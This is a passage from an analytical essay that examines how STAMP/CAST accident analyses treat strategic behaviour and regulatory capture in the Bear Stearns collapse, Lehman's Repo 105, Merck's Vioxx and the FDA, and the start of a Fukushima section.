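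Spencer had the most trouble with the market. Nobody at Bear could change the balance sheet alone, because traders needed buyers for their bonds and a treasurer short of cash needed a lender. The market was therefore Bear's actuator, as a heating element is for a thermostat. It was also Bear's sensor, because the bank learned from prices what its assets were worth. Buyers and lenders could also refuse Bear's terms or set their own, so Spencer analysed them collectively as a controller too, with responsibilities, a context and mistaken beliefs. She admits that this is a major simplification, because nobody runs the market.

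The people who noticed that Bear Stearns was in trouble were the people whose cash it needed, so signs of trouble in effect cut off its funding. A heating element, by contrast, keeps working when the thermometer gives a bad reading. Rumour made this worse. Spencer points out that a sound bank fails if enough of its customers believe it is unsound, whereas believing that a dam has a crack doesn't damage the dam.

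Spencer's model includes strategic behavior. A lender who pulls out of a bank because other lenders may pull out first is acting on a forecast of what they will do, so some components of her control structure anticipate one another. She applied this idea to Bear and its lenders but not to Bear and its regulators.

### The collapse

Two hedge funds that Bear managed declared bankruptcy on 31 July 2007, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the bank a negative outlook on 3 August. Two days later, supervisors from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Bear's main regulator, came to ask about its mortgage holdings. According to *March 2008*, the chapter on Bear in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, executives assured the supervisors that the holdings would shrink once investors returned from their summer holidays. Matthew Eichner, one of the supervisors, said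 later that regulators are not supposed to "listen to happy talk and go away smiling". He thought the executives were stressing the good news rather than being disingenuous.

In January 2008 Bear reported an accounting error. According to Spencer's timeline, Bear discovered that its liquidity, the cash it could readily use, was $5 billion less than it had thought. In the SEC's *Bear Stearns Liquidity Pool Inspection* (2007), a staff record with the wrong year in its heading, $5 billion is instead the level at which the parent company had to notify its regulators. A subsidiary's books showed that the parent owed it $3 billion, when the subsidiary actually owed the parent that amount. The parent paid, which left it with $4.8 billion, just below the reporting threshold.

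John Stacconi, who took responsibility for the error, told the inspectors that if Bear had known, it would have paid only enough to bring the pool down to $5 billion. That would have broken no rule, and the threshold would not have required Bear to notify the SEC. This is a small, hypothetical example of a company adjusting its conduct to the point at which regulatory scrutiny begins.

The SEC responded by asking for daily liquidity reports. On 3 March, ten days before the collapse, its staff inspected the liquidity pool and found "no significant issues". In their notes, however, they called the management of the pool "manually intensive and prone to errors" and recorded that the treasury had no supervisory policies or procedures. Much of their evidence came from interviews with Bear's staff and from Bear's own reports. The inspectors also asked for an internal audit of the main cash system,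 but Bear collapsed before they received it.

On Monday 10 March another rating agency, Moody's, downgraded 15 mortgage securities that Bear had issued. Some headlines shortened this to a downgrade of Bear itself. On Tuesday, Goldman Sachs refused to take Bear as the other party in a routine $5 million trade. It reversed the decision the next day, but news of the refusal had already spread. The SEC's figures show that Bear's liquidity pool fell from $18.1 billion to $11.5 billion on Tuesday and recovered to $12.4 billion on Wednesday. On Thursday it fell to $2 billion, according to testimony by SEC chairman Christopher Cox reported in Calculated Risk (2008).

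That evening Bear told the SEC that it would be "unable to operate normally" on Friday. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $12.9 billion through JP Morgan, but investors read the loan as a bad sign. Bear's shares fell nearly 40 per cent in the first half-hour of trading, according to *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. On Sunday 16 March JP Morgan agreed to buy the bank for $2 a share, and eight days later it raised the price to $10.

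On the day of the emergency loan, the SEC (2008) stated that Bear's capital had exceeded the regulatory standards at the end of February. Bear need not have faked this, because the rules measured a different danger from the one it faced. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC* (2009) reports that Erik Sirri, who directed the SEC division in charge, later testified that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalised securities firm. In CAST terms, this was an honest error in the regulator's process model.

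### Where Spencer recorded strategy

Spencer promises a story with no good guys or bad guys, "only incomplete system designs and inaccurate mental models". To tell it, she assumes that no market participant committed outright fraud and that nobody purposely misrepresented information. She had no inside knowledge of Bear Stearns, so some simplification of this kind was reasonable, but it excludes deliberately distorted feedback from the analysis.

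The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found conduct that casts doubt on the assumption. At the end of each quarter, when investors and rating agencies checked Bear's leverage (assets divided by equity), the bank sold assets, then bought them back at the start of the next quarter. Robert Upton, its former treasurer, called this "window dressing" and said it kept creditors and rating agencies happy. Bear's annual report did disclose that the published balance sheet was smaller than the average month-end one, so a careful reader could have noticed. That disclosure makes fraud hard to allege, but the published figure still wasn't a fair picture of the bank, and Spencer's fourth hazard is that the market cannot judge a bank's creditworthiness.

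The thesis comes closest to describing evasion and capture in its table for federal regulators. The context entry lists banks "constantly looking for (and finding) regulatory loopholes", the growing political and social power of banks, which generally favour looser regulation, and vast differences in pay between regulators and the people they regulate. The table for Bear mentions none of this, and its context entry states that Bear met all the SEC's requirements. The unsafe control actions listed for Bear concern mortgages, repos and the lack of a plan for a run. Its mistaken beliefs concern prices, collateral and staff bonuses, and the table attributes no belief about the SEC to it.

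The tables thus have no entry for a bank's search for loopholes, and they don't record which loophole a bank found, who found it or what it was worth. Yet Spencer's chapter on the history of financial regulation has good examples. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks. Investment banks responded by creating money market funds, which they made as much like bank accounts as possible, even providing cheque books. Such funds later supplied most of Bear's repo loans, then withdrew them. In 1998 Travelers, an insurer that owned an investment bank, merged with the commercial bank Citicorp. The merger plainly broke the law, but the Federal Reserve approved it for two years on condition that the new company, Citigroup, sell what it was not allowed to own. Lobbyists pressed harder for repeal, and in 1999 Congress repealed the separation.

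The CAST tables reduce this history to one unsafe control action by the regulators, who "allowed regulatory distinction between commercial and investment banks to erode". This entry mentions neither the merger nor the lobbying. An analyst could have included both by drawing the control structure as it stood in 1997 and in 2000, with a line from Citigroup to Congress for the lobbying in between.

The gap between regulators' pay and Wall Street salaries could weaken oversight in two ways. Spencer remarks elsewhere that agencies cannot compete with those salaries, which suggests that they struggle to hire people who can follow what the banks are doing. More money for staff would help with that problem. The gap could also make officials lenient toward banks that might later employ them. Only this second problem is a route to regulatory capture, and it calls for something like a waiting period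 before an official may join a bank.

Two decisions about scope explain much of why Spencer's analysis is thin here. She distinguishes regulation (writing rules) from supervision (monitoring a particular firm) and concentrates on regulation. Reports and inspections, which give a bank the most opportunity to manage what its regulator sees, belong to supervision. She also merges the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Treasury into one controller, so her model cannot show gaps between them. Beside her control loop, she notes that another is possible, with the regulators as the controller and Bear and its balance sheet as the controlled process, but she does not analyse it.

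Even so, Spencer recommends that regulators oversee bankers' pay so that it reflects losses as well as gains. If that proves impossible, she would limit pay across the sector. She bases this argument on her control structure, in which a trader can claim a profit at once, but a loss reaches the trader only after shareholders complain to the executive committee, which presses the chief executive, who presses the head of the unit. She accepts greed as a fixed feature of finance and examines the signals that bankers receive, which is a sensible way to bring self-interest into a control model. But she considers self-interest only within the bank, between Bear and its employees.

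The evidence she cites on pay is mixed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann found that top executives made large net gains from 2000 to 2008 despite their losses in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found little evidence that tying a chief executive's pay to the share price affected how well a bank did in the crisis. They concluded that chief executives who made bad bets had believed the bets would also benefit shareholders. If so, better incentives would not have prevented the bets, though they might have made people check them more carefully.

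### The Commission's findings and the charge of villains

Spencer compares her results with the Commission's chapter on Bear, the closest thing to an official accident report. The two sets of findings, in shortened form, are these:

| | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Spencer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Risky mortgage assets, short-term borrowing and high leverage, followed by runs | A distressed market could no longer act for Bear, which had no plan for sudden change |
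| Longer-term cause | Weak governance and risk management; inadequate supervision by the SEC | Neither Bear nor its regulators understood its place in the system; no emergency backing |
| Pay | Bonuses based on return on equity rewarded leverage and short-term gains | Profits reached employees by a short route, losses by a long one |

Spencer's account and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's are mostly compatible. Spencer better explains why the money disappeared so fast, but the Commission names things that somebody could have ordered Bear to change. They differ more about the regulators. Spencer blames a complicated system that focused too much on individual balance sheets, while the Commission concludes that the SEC could have required more capital and halted risky practices, and chose not to.

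Michael Halloran, a senior adviser to Cox, told the Commission that he had asked Sirri, "Why can't we make them reduce risk?" According to Halloran, Sirri answered that the SEC's job was to protect the banks' customers, not to tell the banks how to run their companies. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that Sirri's division knew Bear's mortgage holdings exceeded the bank's internal limits and made no effort to restrict them. The inspector general adds that he had no specific evidence that such lapses caused the collapse.

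The Commission also goes further on influence, concluding that the financial industry "itself played a key role in weakening regulatory constraints" and pointing to heavy spending on lobbying and campaigns. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a serious allegation of capture but not proof, because the spending doesn't show that any decision changed as a result. The Citigroup merger comes closer to proof because the merger, the lobbying and the new law followed one another within two years.

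Spencer charges that the Commission tries to highlight "villains" who can serve as scapegoats. Her example is its treatment of Warren Spector, the co-president who oversaw the two failed hedge funds. The chapter reports that he had received more than $98 million and that Bear never asked him to return any of it, but she complains that it gives no context for such sums. Her objection to the tone has some merit, since the chapter also repeats a colleague's remark that Jimmy Cayne, the chief executive, played a lot of golf and bridge, which doesn't help explain the firm's repo borrowing.

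But the chapter does give context. It describes how Bear calculated bonuses and how senior executives took about half of theirs in shares they had to hold for five years. It also quotes the chief risk officer, who explained that pay took a larger share of revenue in 2007, when Bear was losing money, because revenue had fallen and proportionate pay cuts might have driven many employees away. A CAST analyst would put that sort of reason under context.

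In its general conclusions, which Spencer does not compare with her own, the Commission rejects scapegoating. It says that blaming greed and hubris "would be simplistic" and that a crisis of that size "cannot be the work of a few bad actors". It points instead to "the failure to account for human weakness". Spencer similarly writes that a safer system should not depend on executives losing their greed. The Commission did set out to identify who was responsible, and it named chief executives and senior regulators as a group, but this is not the same as looking for villains. Whether an accident analysis should identify who was responsible is a separate question.

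Only the Commission's six Democrats endorsed its findings, as KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011) reports, and its four Republicans dissented. One dissent called the majority's explanation "too broad", which is nearly the opposite of Spencer's complaint. Spencer also faults the Commission for making no recommendations, but Congress had not asked it for any.

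### How the investment banks came under the SEC

Until 2004 the SEC regulated the investment banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but nobody in the United States supervised the parent companies as a whole. European regulators then said they would regulate the banks' European operations unless a competent American regulator supervised each whole group. The banks asked the SEC to do it. Halloran (2009) writes in *Systemic Risks and the Bear Stearns Crisis* that they were adamant that they did not want a banking regulator, because they feared one would make them reduce their leverage.

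The fear was realistic. At the end of January 2008 Bear had $476 billion of assets and $12 billion of equity, a ratio of nearly 40 to 1. Bank of America, which had a banking regulator, was at 11.6 to 1. The SEC set no limit on leverage for the banks in its new programme. It exempted their broker-dealers from its standard capital rule and let them use their own risk models instead. It judged the parent companies by an international standard, Basel II, which counts assets by their estimated risk. On that measure Bear's $476 billion of assets counted as $120 billion, and its equity looked adequate at 10 per cent.

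The banks also persuaded the SEC to leave much of their repo business out of the calculation. They called it a "matched book" because they lent to one party what they borrowed from another. Halloran objects that the borrowing fell due within days. If Bear's lenders stopped renewing their loans, having a matched book would not produce any cash.

None of this was evasion. The banks asked openly for more supervision than they had before, and they got it. Nor does it prove capture, because Halloran says that leverage was already high when the banks arrived and rose only somewhat afterwards. It is strong evidence of strategy, though. The banks predicted how two possible regulators would treat them and approached the one they expected to be easier. (Halloran had warned colleagues about the mortgage market and has a reputation to protect, but Spencer's history agrees with him about the European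 threat.)

The inspector general's audit found that the SEC, as the new regulator, approved Bear's entry before it had finished inspecting the bank. The SEC later let the banks' internal auditors do critical work on risk management systems that its own rule assigned to external auditors. The audit comes closest to describing a loophole in its finding that Bear complied with the capital and liquidity requirements but not with "the spirit" of certain Basel II standards.

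SEC officials often said that they had little power over the banks because the banks could leave the programme at any time. Halloran disputes this, arguing that the SEC could have rewritten its rules to prevent a withdrawal, or delayed one for years. Even if he is right about the law, officials who believed that a bank might leave had a reason not to press it. That belief belongs in the regulator's process model, and the banks had no reason to correct it.

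An analyst could record the banks' forecast about a banking regulator in the company's process model. Including the request and the matched-book argument would require adding a line of influence from the banks to the SEC. Showing the change itself would require one diagram of the control loop for 2003 and another for 2005. Spencer describes the programme in her historical chapter, but her control structure depicts 2008. It shows the SEC above Bear without showing that Bear had helped to put it there.

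### Countrywide's change of regulator

The mortgage lender Countrywide changed regulators in March 2007. Its bank legally gave up its national charter and became a savings association, which moved it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. In January 2008 Bank of America agreed to buy the failing company for $4.1 billion. *Forecasting failure* (2016), another MIT thesis, attributes the wider housing collapse to low mortgage standards and swings in the federal funds rate, and argues that analysts could have predicted Countrywide's failure.

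The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticised the government for letting financial firms choose their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor". Spencer's appendix on the agencies suggests how such a race could work. Both offices were funded by payments from the institutions they supervised. An agency funded this way loses income when a large bank leaves and gains income when one arrives, so even the possibility of a move gives it a reason to accommodate banks.

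An analyst would need to know what Countrywide's executives expected from the new supervisor before concluding from the change of charter that the company wanted leniency. The executives could forecast other outcomes accurately. The Commission found that they had recognised years earlier that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and that they kept lending.

Any such expectation would go in the company's process model, and the agencies' dependence on fees would go in the regulator's context. Showing Countrywide's change of regulator again requires diagrams from two dates. Even those would look almost identical, because Countrywide was below its regulator in both years and only the name in the upper box changed. The change does not belong under distorted feedback, since Countrywide could switch regulators without lying to anyone. It is also a poor fit for the company's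 unsafe control actions, because a new charter is not a command to anything below the company.

Spencer's first recommendation, a single body to oversee the whole financial sector, would end this kind of choice, although the choice doesn't appear in her tables. The government moved in that direction in 2011, when the Comptroller's office took over the thrift agency's supervisory work. However, companies can still influence a single regulator, and it can still fail. Halloran notes that Britain had something like one, the Financial Services Authority, and suffered the same turmoil.

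### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off the worst of the panic, used a more elaborate form of Bear's window dressing. In an ordinary repo, the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet because the deal counts as a loan. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 per cent of the cash it received, which it argued let it book a sale under the accounting rules of the time. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities back.

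A bank with $100 of assets and $4 of equity has a leverage ratio of 25 to 1. If it "sells" $10 of assets and repays $10 of debt, it reports $90 of assets against the same $4 of equity, a ratio of 22.5 to 1. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. Lehman's public accounts did not disclose the practice.

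Repo 105 fits most obviously under distorted feedback, since investors and rating agencies received a leverage figure that did not describe the bank they were dealing with. But it differs from a forged log because Lehman did hand over the securities and did owe less on the last day of the quarter. Lehman changed the process at the moment of measurement without tampering with the gauge, much as the managers of the imaginary chemical company run the scrubber while the inspector is there.

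If the balance sheet is the controlled process, the order to make these trades also fits well among the company's unsafe control actions, because it acts on that process and leads directly to Spencer's fourth hazard. The company's process model would include the knowledge that made the scheme worth the expense, which was that outsiders looked at leverage only four times a year. An analyst who recorded all three could easily find a remedy, such as requiring banks to publish their average daily leverage. A bank would then gain very little from lowering its leverage on the last day of the quarter.

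## Vioxx: Merck and the Food and Drug Administration

In their study of the painkiller Vioxx, Leveson and colleagues consider self-interest throughout the American drug safety system, including at the regulator, whereas Spencer considered it only inside the bank. They also add a kind of diagram that shows how pressures build up and offset one another over time. Their analysis represents an industry's influence on its regulator better than the offshore and banking analyses do, but it omits much of what Merck, the drug's manufacturer, did.

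Merck sold Vioxx mainly to people with arthritis. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block both COX-2, an enzyme that causes pain and inflammation, and COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx targeted only COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it and annual sales had passed $2.5 billion, as the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

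*A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* (Couturier, 2010) gives an estimate of 27,000 American deaths. *Mechanisms of regulatory capture* (Heims and Moxon, 2023) cites an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 American heart attacks, of which 30 to 40 per cent may have been fatal. That would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

Couturier wrote his study as a master's thesis under Leveson, and the paper by Leveson and colleagues draws on it. Leveson also covers the case in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she places it in the chapter on STPA because her main interest is redesigning the system.

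### Self-interest without malevolence

The paper assumes that each group pursues its own goals as well as it can, given its incentives, and that the combined result is not what is best for society. It states, "We do not assume that anyone is malevolent", and later adds that nobody wanted people to be injured.

Both statements can be true, because people can cause harm without wanting it. A sales manager who wants a drug to sell and an official who wants to finish a review on time may together put patients at risk. Ruling out malevolence doesn't rule out deceit either, since a manager may hide a bad result to protect sales while sincerely hoping that no patient dies. But the paper attributes poor decisions to conflicting pressures or a lack of information about consequences, and this explanation does not cover a manager who has the information and keeps it from others.

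Drug regulation also differs from most safety engineering in that doing nothing can be dangerous. Patients go untreated when a good drug stays off the market, while a missile left in its silo harms nobody. The Vioxx analysis therefore treats both an unsafe drug and a missing treatment as hazards. This makes strategic behaviour harder to recognise, because a company that argues for its own drug may be right even though it is acting in its own interest.

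The Vioxx control structure is more detailed than the ones for Macondo and Bear Stearns. It divides the drug company into scientists, business leaders, sales staff and investors. Within the FDA, it separates the Office of New Drugs, which reviews applications, from the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors drugs already on sale. Trade associations have their own box, and the labels on the lines include "industry group pressures", "political pressures" and "user fees". This gives more detail than the single word "Lobbies" in Pereira and colleagues' diagram, but the labels still don't show what anyone asked for or whether they got it.

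### Reinforcing and balancing loops

The Vioxx analysis shows change over time using system dynamics, a method of modelling how quantities affect one another. Arrows connect the quantities in a diagram. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, so more advertising leads to more prescriptions. A minus sign means they move in opposite directions, so more reports of side effects lead to fewer prescriptions.

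Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as when interest left in a bank account earns more interest. In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a room cools and the thermostat turns on the heat. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and one with an even number, or none, is reinforcing.

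The simplest model of Vioxx has a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop. In the reinforcing loop, more prescriptions raise the company's earnings, the company spends part of them on marketing, and the marketing persuades doctors to prescribe more. In the balancing loop, more prescriptions cause more side effects, and doctors notice them and prescribe less. In theory, the loops settle at a point where doctors prescribe the drug only when its benefits outweigh its risks.

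Delay can keep evidence of harm from limiting prescriptions. If prescriptions double every year and the evidence takes two years to reach doctors, what they see reflects only a quarter of current use. Vioxx was especially prone to delay because heart attacks are common among the older people who took it, so an individual doctor had little reason to suspect the drug. Leveson and colleagues point to another delay, between data on serious harm becoming available and being published. They represent this delay as a feature of the system, and their diagram would look the same whether researchers were slow or a company was stalling.

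### The recall loops and user fees

Another model covers the decision to withdraw a drug or change its label, which either the company or the FDA might make. In simplified form, its main loops are these:

| Loop | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Company pressure | Higher expected earnings give the company more reason to resist warnings; fewer warnings raise expected earnings | Reinforcing |
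| Liability | More harm raises the risk of lawsuits, which makes the company likelier to withdraw the drug | Balancing |
| Safety office | More harm leads the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology to press for action | Balancing |
| User fees | More profitable drugs on the market bring in more fees, which give the Office of New Drugs a reason to keep them there | Reinforcing |

A company that has spent heavily on a drug tries to sell it to more patients and to win approval for new uses. It may also ask the FDA to soften a warning. If it succeeds, the drug is worth more, and the company has more reason to fight the next warning. Two links in this loop are negative, because company pressure makes a warning less likely and a warning would reduce earnings.

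The liability loop depends on what managers expect to pay. A company that expects to pay late, and perhaps not at all, has less reason to withdraw a drug early. Merck fought each Vioxx case separately and won most of those that reached trial. It announced a $4.85 billion settlement in November 2007, three years after the withdrawal, according to Chemistry World. The sum was less than two years of Vioxx sales at their 2004 rate.

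Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay user fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. The industry agreed to pay to get faster reviews, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. When Vioxx was on sale, the FDA could spend the fees only on approvals. Leveson and colleagues infer that the Office of New Drugs had to keep enough profitable drugs on the market to preserve its funding. If so, the fees would favour the industry even if no company asked for special treatment and no official intended to give it.

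The inference is weaker than it looks. According to the paper, Congress sets targets for the total amount the fees raise. If that total is roughly fixed, losing one drug need not reduce the office's income much. Carrigan made a similar objection about the rents that the MMS kept. The same part of the model includes good reasons for leaving a drug on sale, such as unclear evidence of harm or a lack of alternative treatments. An analyst looking for capture would have to separate their influence from that of the fees.

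Protecting its reputation gave the office another reason to resist a recall, which the model also includes. Its staff work with companies on the design of drug studies, as the National Academies describe, so a recall can reflect badly on their advice as well as on the approval.

There is better evidence that the user-fee law affected approvals through the deadlines it introduced, though rushing approvals is a different problem from being reluctant to recall drugs. Daniel Carpenter, who with Moss warned against diagnosing capture too easily, found with other colleagues that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that the drugs approved then fared differently once on sale. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that they attribute this to the law's harmful effect on FDA decisions. The drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their class, which counts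 against the explanation that they were riskier to begin with.

The safety office only advised the Office of New Drugs and could not order a recall itself. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, David Graham, a safety reviewer at the FDA, told the Senate in November 2004 that the agency's procedures and culture made it impossible to investigate drugs adequately. Psaty, later a co-author of the STAMP paper, also testified about Vioxx and the heart (Psaty, 2004).

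### Expert review and the 2007 reforms

Experts reviewed the models individually and in two group sessions, which included representatives of drug companies, their trade association, the FDA, healthcare providers and academics. Such a review is a good way to find pressures that the modellers overlooked, provided that a participant is willing to mention them. Drug company representatives would have had little reason to disclose tactics for handling the FDA.

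System dynamics models have equations behind them, so analysts can run them as simulations and compare the results with history. The Vioxx study could check only parts of its models this way, because companies owned much of the data, the Vioxx lawsuits kept some of it from release, and some had never existed. It therefore used the models qualitatively, to trace only the direction of each effect, not its size. This is a serious limit for a study of influence, because the arrow from user fees to official reluctance looks the same whether fees determine every recall decision or none.

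Congress changed the system in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Leveson and colleagues concluded that most of the changes would have the intended effect. The FDA gained the authority to change a label without the manufacturer's consent and to require further safety studies. Better databases would shorten the delay in the balancing loop. (FDA scientists had needed outside records, from the health organisation Kaiser Permanente, to establish that Vioxx was linked to serious heart disease.)

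They worried more about how Congress paid for it. The Act raised the target for user fees and assigned about a tenth of the money to monitoring drugs after approval. This would give the safety office more staff but also make it depend for funding on the companies whose drugs it might want to withdraw. They preferred general government funds, as the Institute of Medicine had recommended, and a fully independent safety office.

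The Act also restricted waivers for advisers with conflicts of interest. The authors replied that many of the best-qualified experts have ties to the industry, and suggested making service on an FDA committee more rewarding. This suggestion applies their premise sensibly, because it changes what experts gain from serving instead of just telling them not to be biased. They also warned that the Act concentrated on the FDA and did little about the pressures on doctors.

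### The study Merck did not run

Drug companies must report all information about adverse events to the FDA. Leveson and colleagues observe that this requirement gives companies an incentive to avoid studies that might show a drug to be dangerous. A company that avoids such studies breaks no reporting rule, but the FDA learns less, partly because of the reporting requirement.

This is the paper's clearest example of a strategic firm, because the company forecasts what it would have to report and adjusts its research accordingly. But the example gets only a sentence or two, and neither published model has a variable for studies that a company decides not to run. An analyst could add one, with a positive link to it from the strictness of the reporting rule and a negative link from it to the evidence of harm.

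Merck did decide against such a study, though apparently for another reason. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) draws on internal documents that emerged in lawsuits and on press reports about them. In 2000, while competing with Pfizer's similar drug, Celebrex, Merck discussed a trial of Vioxx's effect on the heart. It feared the trial would send the "wrong signal" about its confidence in Vioxx, and saw no "compelling marketing need" for one. Merck's recorded worry was about customers, not about what it would have to tell the FDA, so a softer reporting rule might not have changed the decision. A regulator with the power to order the trial could have done so whichever motive Merck had.

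In a 1997 e-mail, Briggs Morrison of Merck warned that patients in a Vioxx trial who were not taking aspirin, which thins the blood, would have more clots and that this would "kill the drug". In another e-mail that year, his colleague Alise Reicin suggested leaving out patients at high risk of heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Merck's main trial did leave them out. Leaving them out can protect patients, because a trial that forbids aspirin could endanger people who need it, but the reason Reicin gave was to hide the difference. Her suggestion resembles Lehman's quarter-end trades in that the company influences the measurement by choosing what there is to measure.

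### What Merck told doctors and the FDA

The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 0.4 per cent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of the naproxen patients. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000.

Berman shows how the article played down the heart attacks. It gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart results as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, so readers saw a ratio of 0.2 instead of its inverse, 5. The article also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The journal's editors said that at least two of the article's authors knew about them, and calculated that including them raised the ratio from 4.25 to 5.

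The article explained the difference by suggesting that naproxen protected the heart. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had written in March 2000 that the heart problems were "clearly there" and that the drug's mechanism caused them, as the company had feared. In January 2001 he wrote to senior executives that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference, and that the FDA would never allow the risk to be "fully dismissed". This second message records how he expected the FDA to respond, which is the kind of evidence an analyst needs for the company's process model.

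The FDA received fuller data than the journal's readers did. Merck sent it a graph of how heart attacks accumulated during the trial, and an FDA reviewer noted that no placebo-controlled trial supported the naproxen explanation. "Distorted feedback" therefore describes what Merck told doctors better than what it told its regulator. The distinction matters in a control diagram because doctors, who decide which patients take the drug, are controllers too. Merck trained its sales staff to evade doctors' questions about heart attacks, in an exercise called "Dodgeball Vioxx".

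In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee discussed the trial. The agency had granted conflict-of-interest waivers to several members. The committee recommended that the label mention the heart risk but did not call for a new trial. Six months later one of its members, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, and two colleagues published an article calling such a trial "mandatory". Merck meanwhile disputed the label with the FDA for nearly two years, by Berman's account, and secured a version that placed the heart risk below the benefit to the stomach. In this example of the company-pressure loop, Merck could delay and weaken the warning without hiding the data from the agency, because the FDA could not yet impose a label.

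Berman is a severe critic who writes of a "betrayal of public trust", and the e-mails come from lawsuits in which the plaintiffs wanted damaging ones. By contrast, a review that Merck commissioned concluded that its senior executives had not mishandled the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*. Neither source is neutral, but the e-mails date from the time of the decisions. They show that senior scientists had information about the risk and doubted the company's explanation, though not that anyone wanted patients to be hurt. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain what happened. The e-mails also support dividing the company in the diagram. In August 2001 Morrison himself called one of Merck's data analyses "wishful thinking".

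### Was the British regulator captured?

The British regulator, the Medicines Control Agency, approved Vioxx in June 1999 and, like the FDA, left it on the market until Merck withdrew it. Heims and Moxon examined 13 of the agency's decisions, using official papers, committee minutes and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They tested three ways the industry might have captured the agency.

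For each way of capturing a regulator, they listed the traces it should leave, then asked whether each trace would have to be there if capture had occurred and whether anything else could explain it. For instance, a company that captures a regulator by swamping it with information must send a lot of information, but an honest company may do the same because the rules require it, so the volume alone is weak evidence of capture.

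Heims and Moxon looked first at the revolving door, meaning officials or advisers who stand to gain from the industry. One adviser, Professor Langman, was a Merck consultant and led a Vioxx trial that the company funded. He left the room when his committee discussed the licence. In 2001 the chair asked him to stay, because of his expertise, while the committee discussed new safety concerns. He took no part in the decision, and the committee recommended a stricter label. Heims and Moxon conclude that his influence was limited, though they had only minutes of the meetings, not transcripts.

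They found little sign of overload. Merck's application ran to 270 volumes, but the agency's staff assessed it competently and asked for more.

The evidence was more mixed on cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's views. Like Merck, the agency gave more weight to randomised trials than to observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care. It was less critical of observational studies that supported the naproxen explanation than of those that pointed to a risk from Vioxx, and it did not consider that the company might be withholding data. But preferring randomised trials is normal in medicine, and the agency did tighten the label in 2002, largely because of independent studies.

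Their conclusion that regulatory capture was limited is persuasive for the three routes they tested. They gave less attention to the agency's dependence on industry fees, finding no sign that fees affected these decisions but calling for further research. They also note that a recommended new warning took more than six months to appear on the label, which might reflect pressure from Merck. Their conclusion concerns Britain, whereas the FDA had its own funding rules and its own dispute between offices.

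Unlike Carpenter and Moss, Heims and Moxon allow that capture can occur without the industry intending it. They therefore study only how officials decided, not what Merck intended. This is reasonable in a test of capture, but it leaves out evasion, which in this case needs to be considered alongside the officials' decisions. The British agency kept saying that it needed data from randomised trials to reach a firm conclusion. Companies pay for most such trials, and Merck had chosen not to run the one that would have settled the matter. Meanwhile, Merck told the agency that observational studies were too limited to count against the drug. When a regulator demands one kind of evidence and a company largely controls its supply, a dangerous drug can stay on sale even if no official is captured and no report is false.

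The decisive evidence came in 2004 from a trial Merck was running to see whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. The trial compared the drug with a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen. Merck's search for a new use, part of the reinforcing loop, had produced the result that ended sales. European regulators have since gained the power to demand specific safety trials after approving a drug, but Heims and Moxon describe the results as patchy, because by then the company already has approval, the main thing a regulator can offer.

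## Fukushima: TEPCO and Japan's nuclear regulator

Before the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the plant's owner, TEPCO, pressed its regulator to delay and soften safety rules. Uesako (2016) states this openly in *STAMP Applied to Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Disaster*, but he lists it among the circumstances behind the regulator's failures, not among TEPCO's unsafe acts. He wrote the analysis as a master's thesis under Leveson, using official investigations, press reports and comments from people close to the industry.

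Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's north-eastern coast. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the cooling systems needed electricity. The earthquake also caused a tsunami, which flooded most of the emergency generators. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached about 11.5 to 15.5 metres. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

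### The planned control structure

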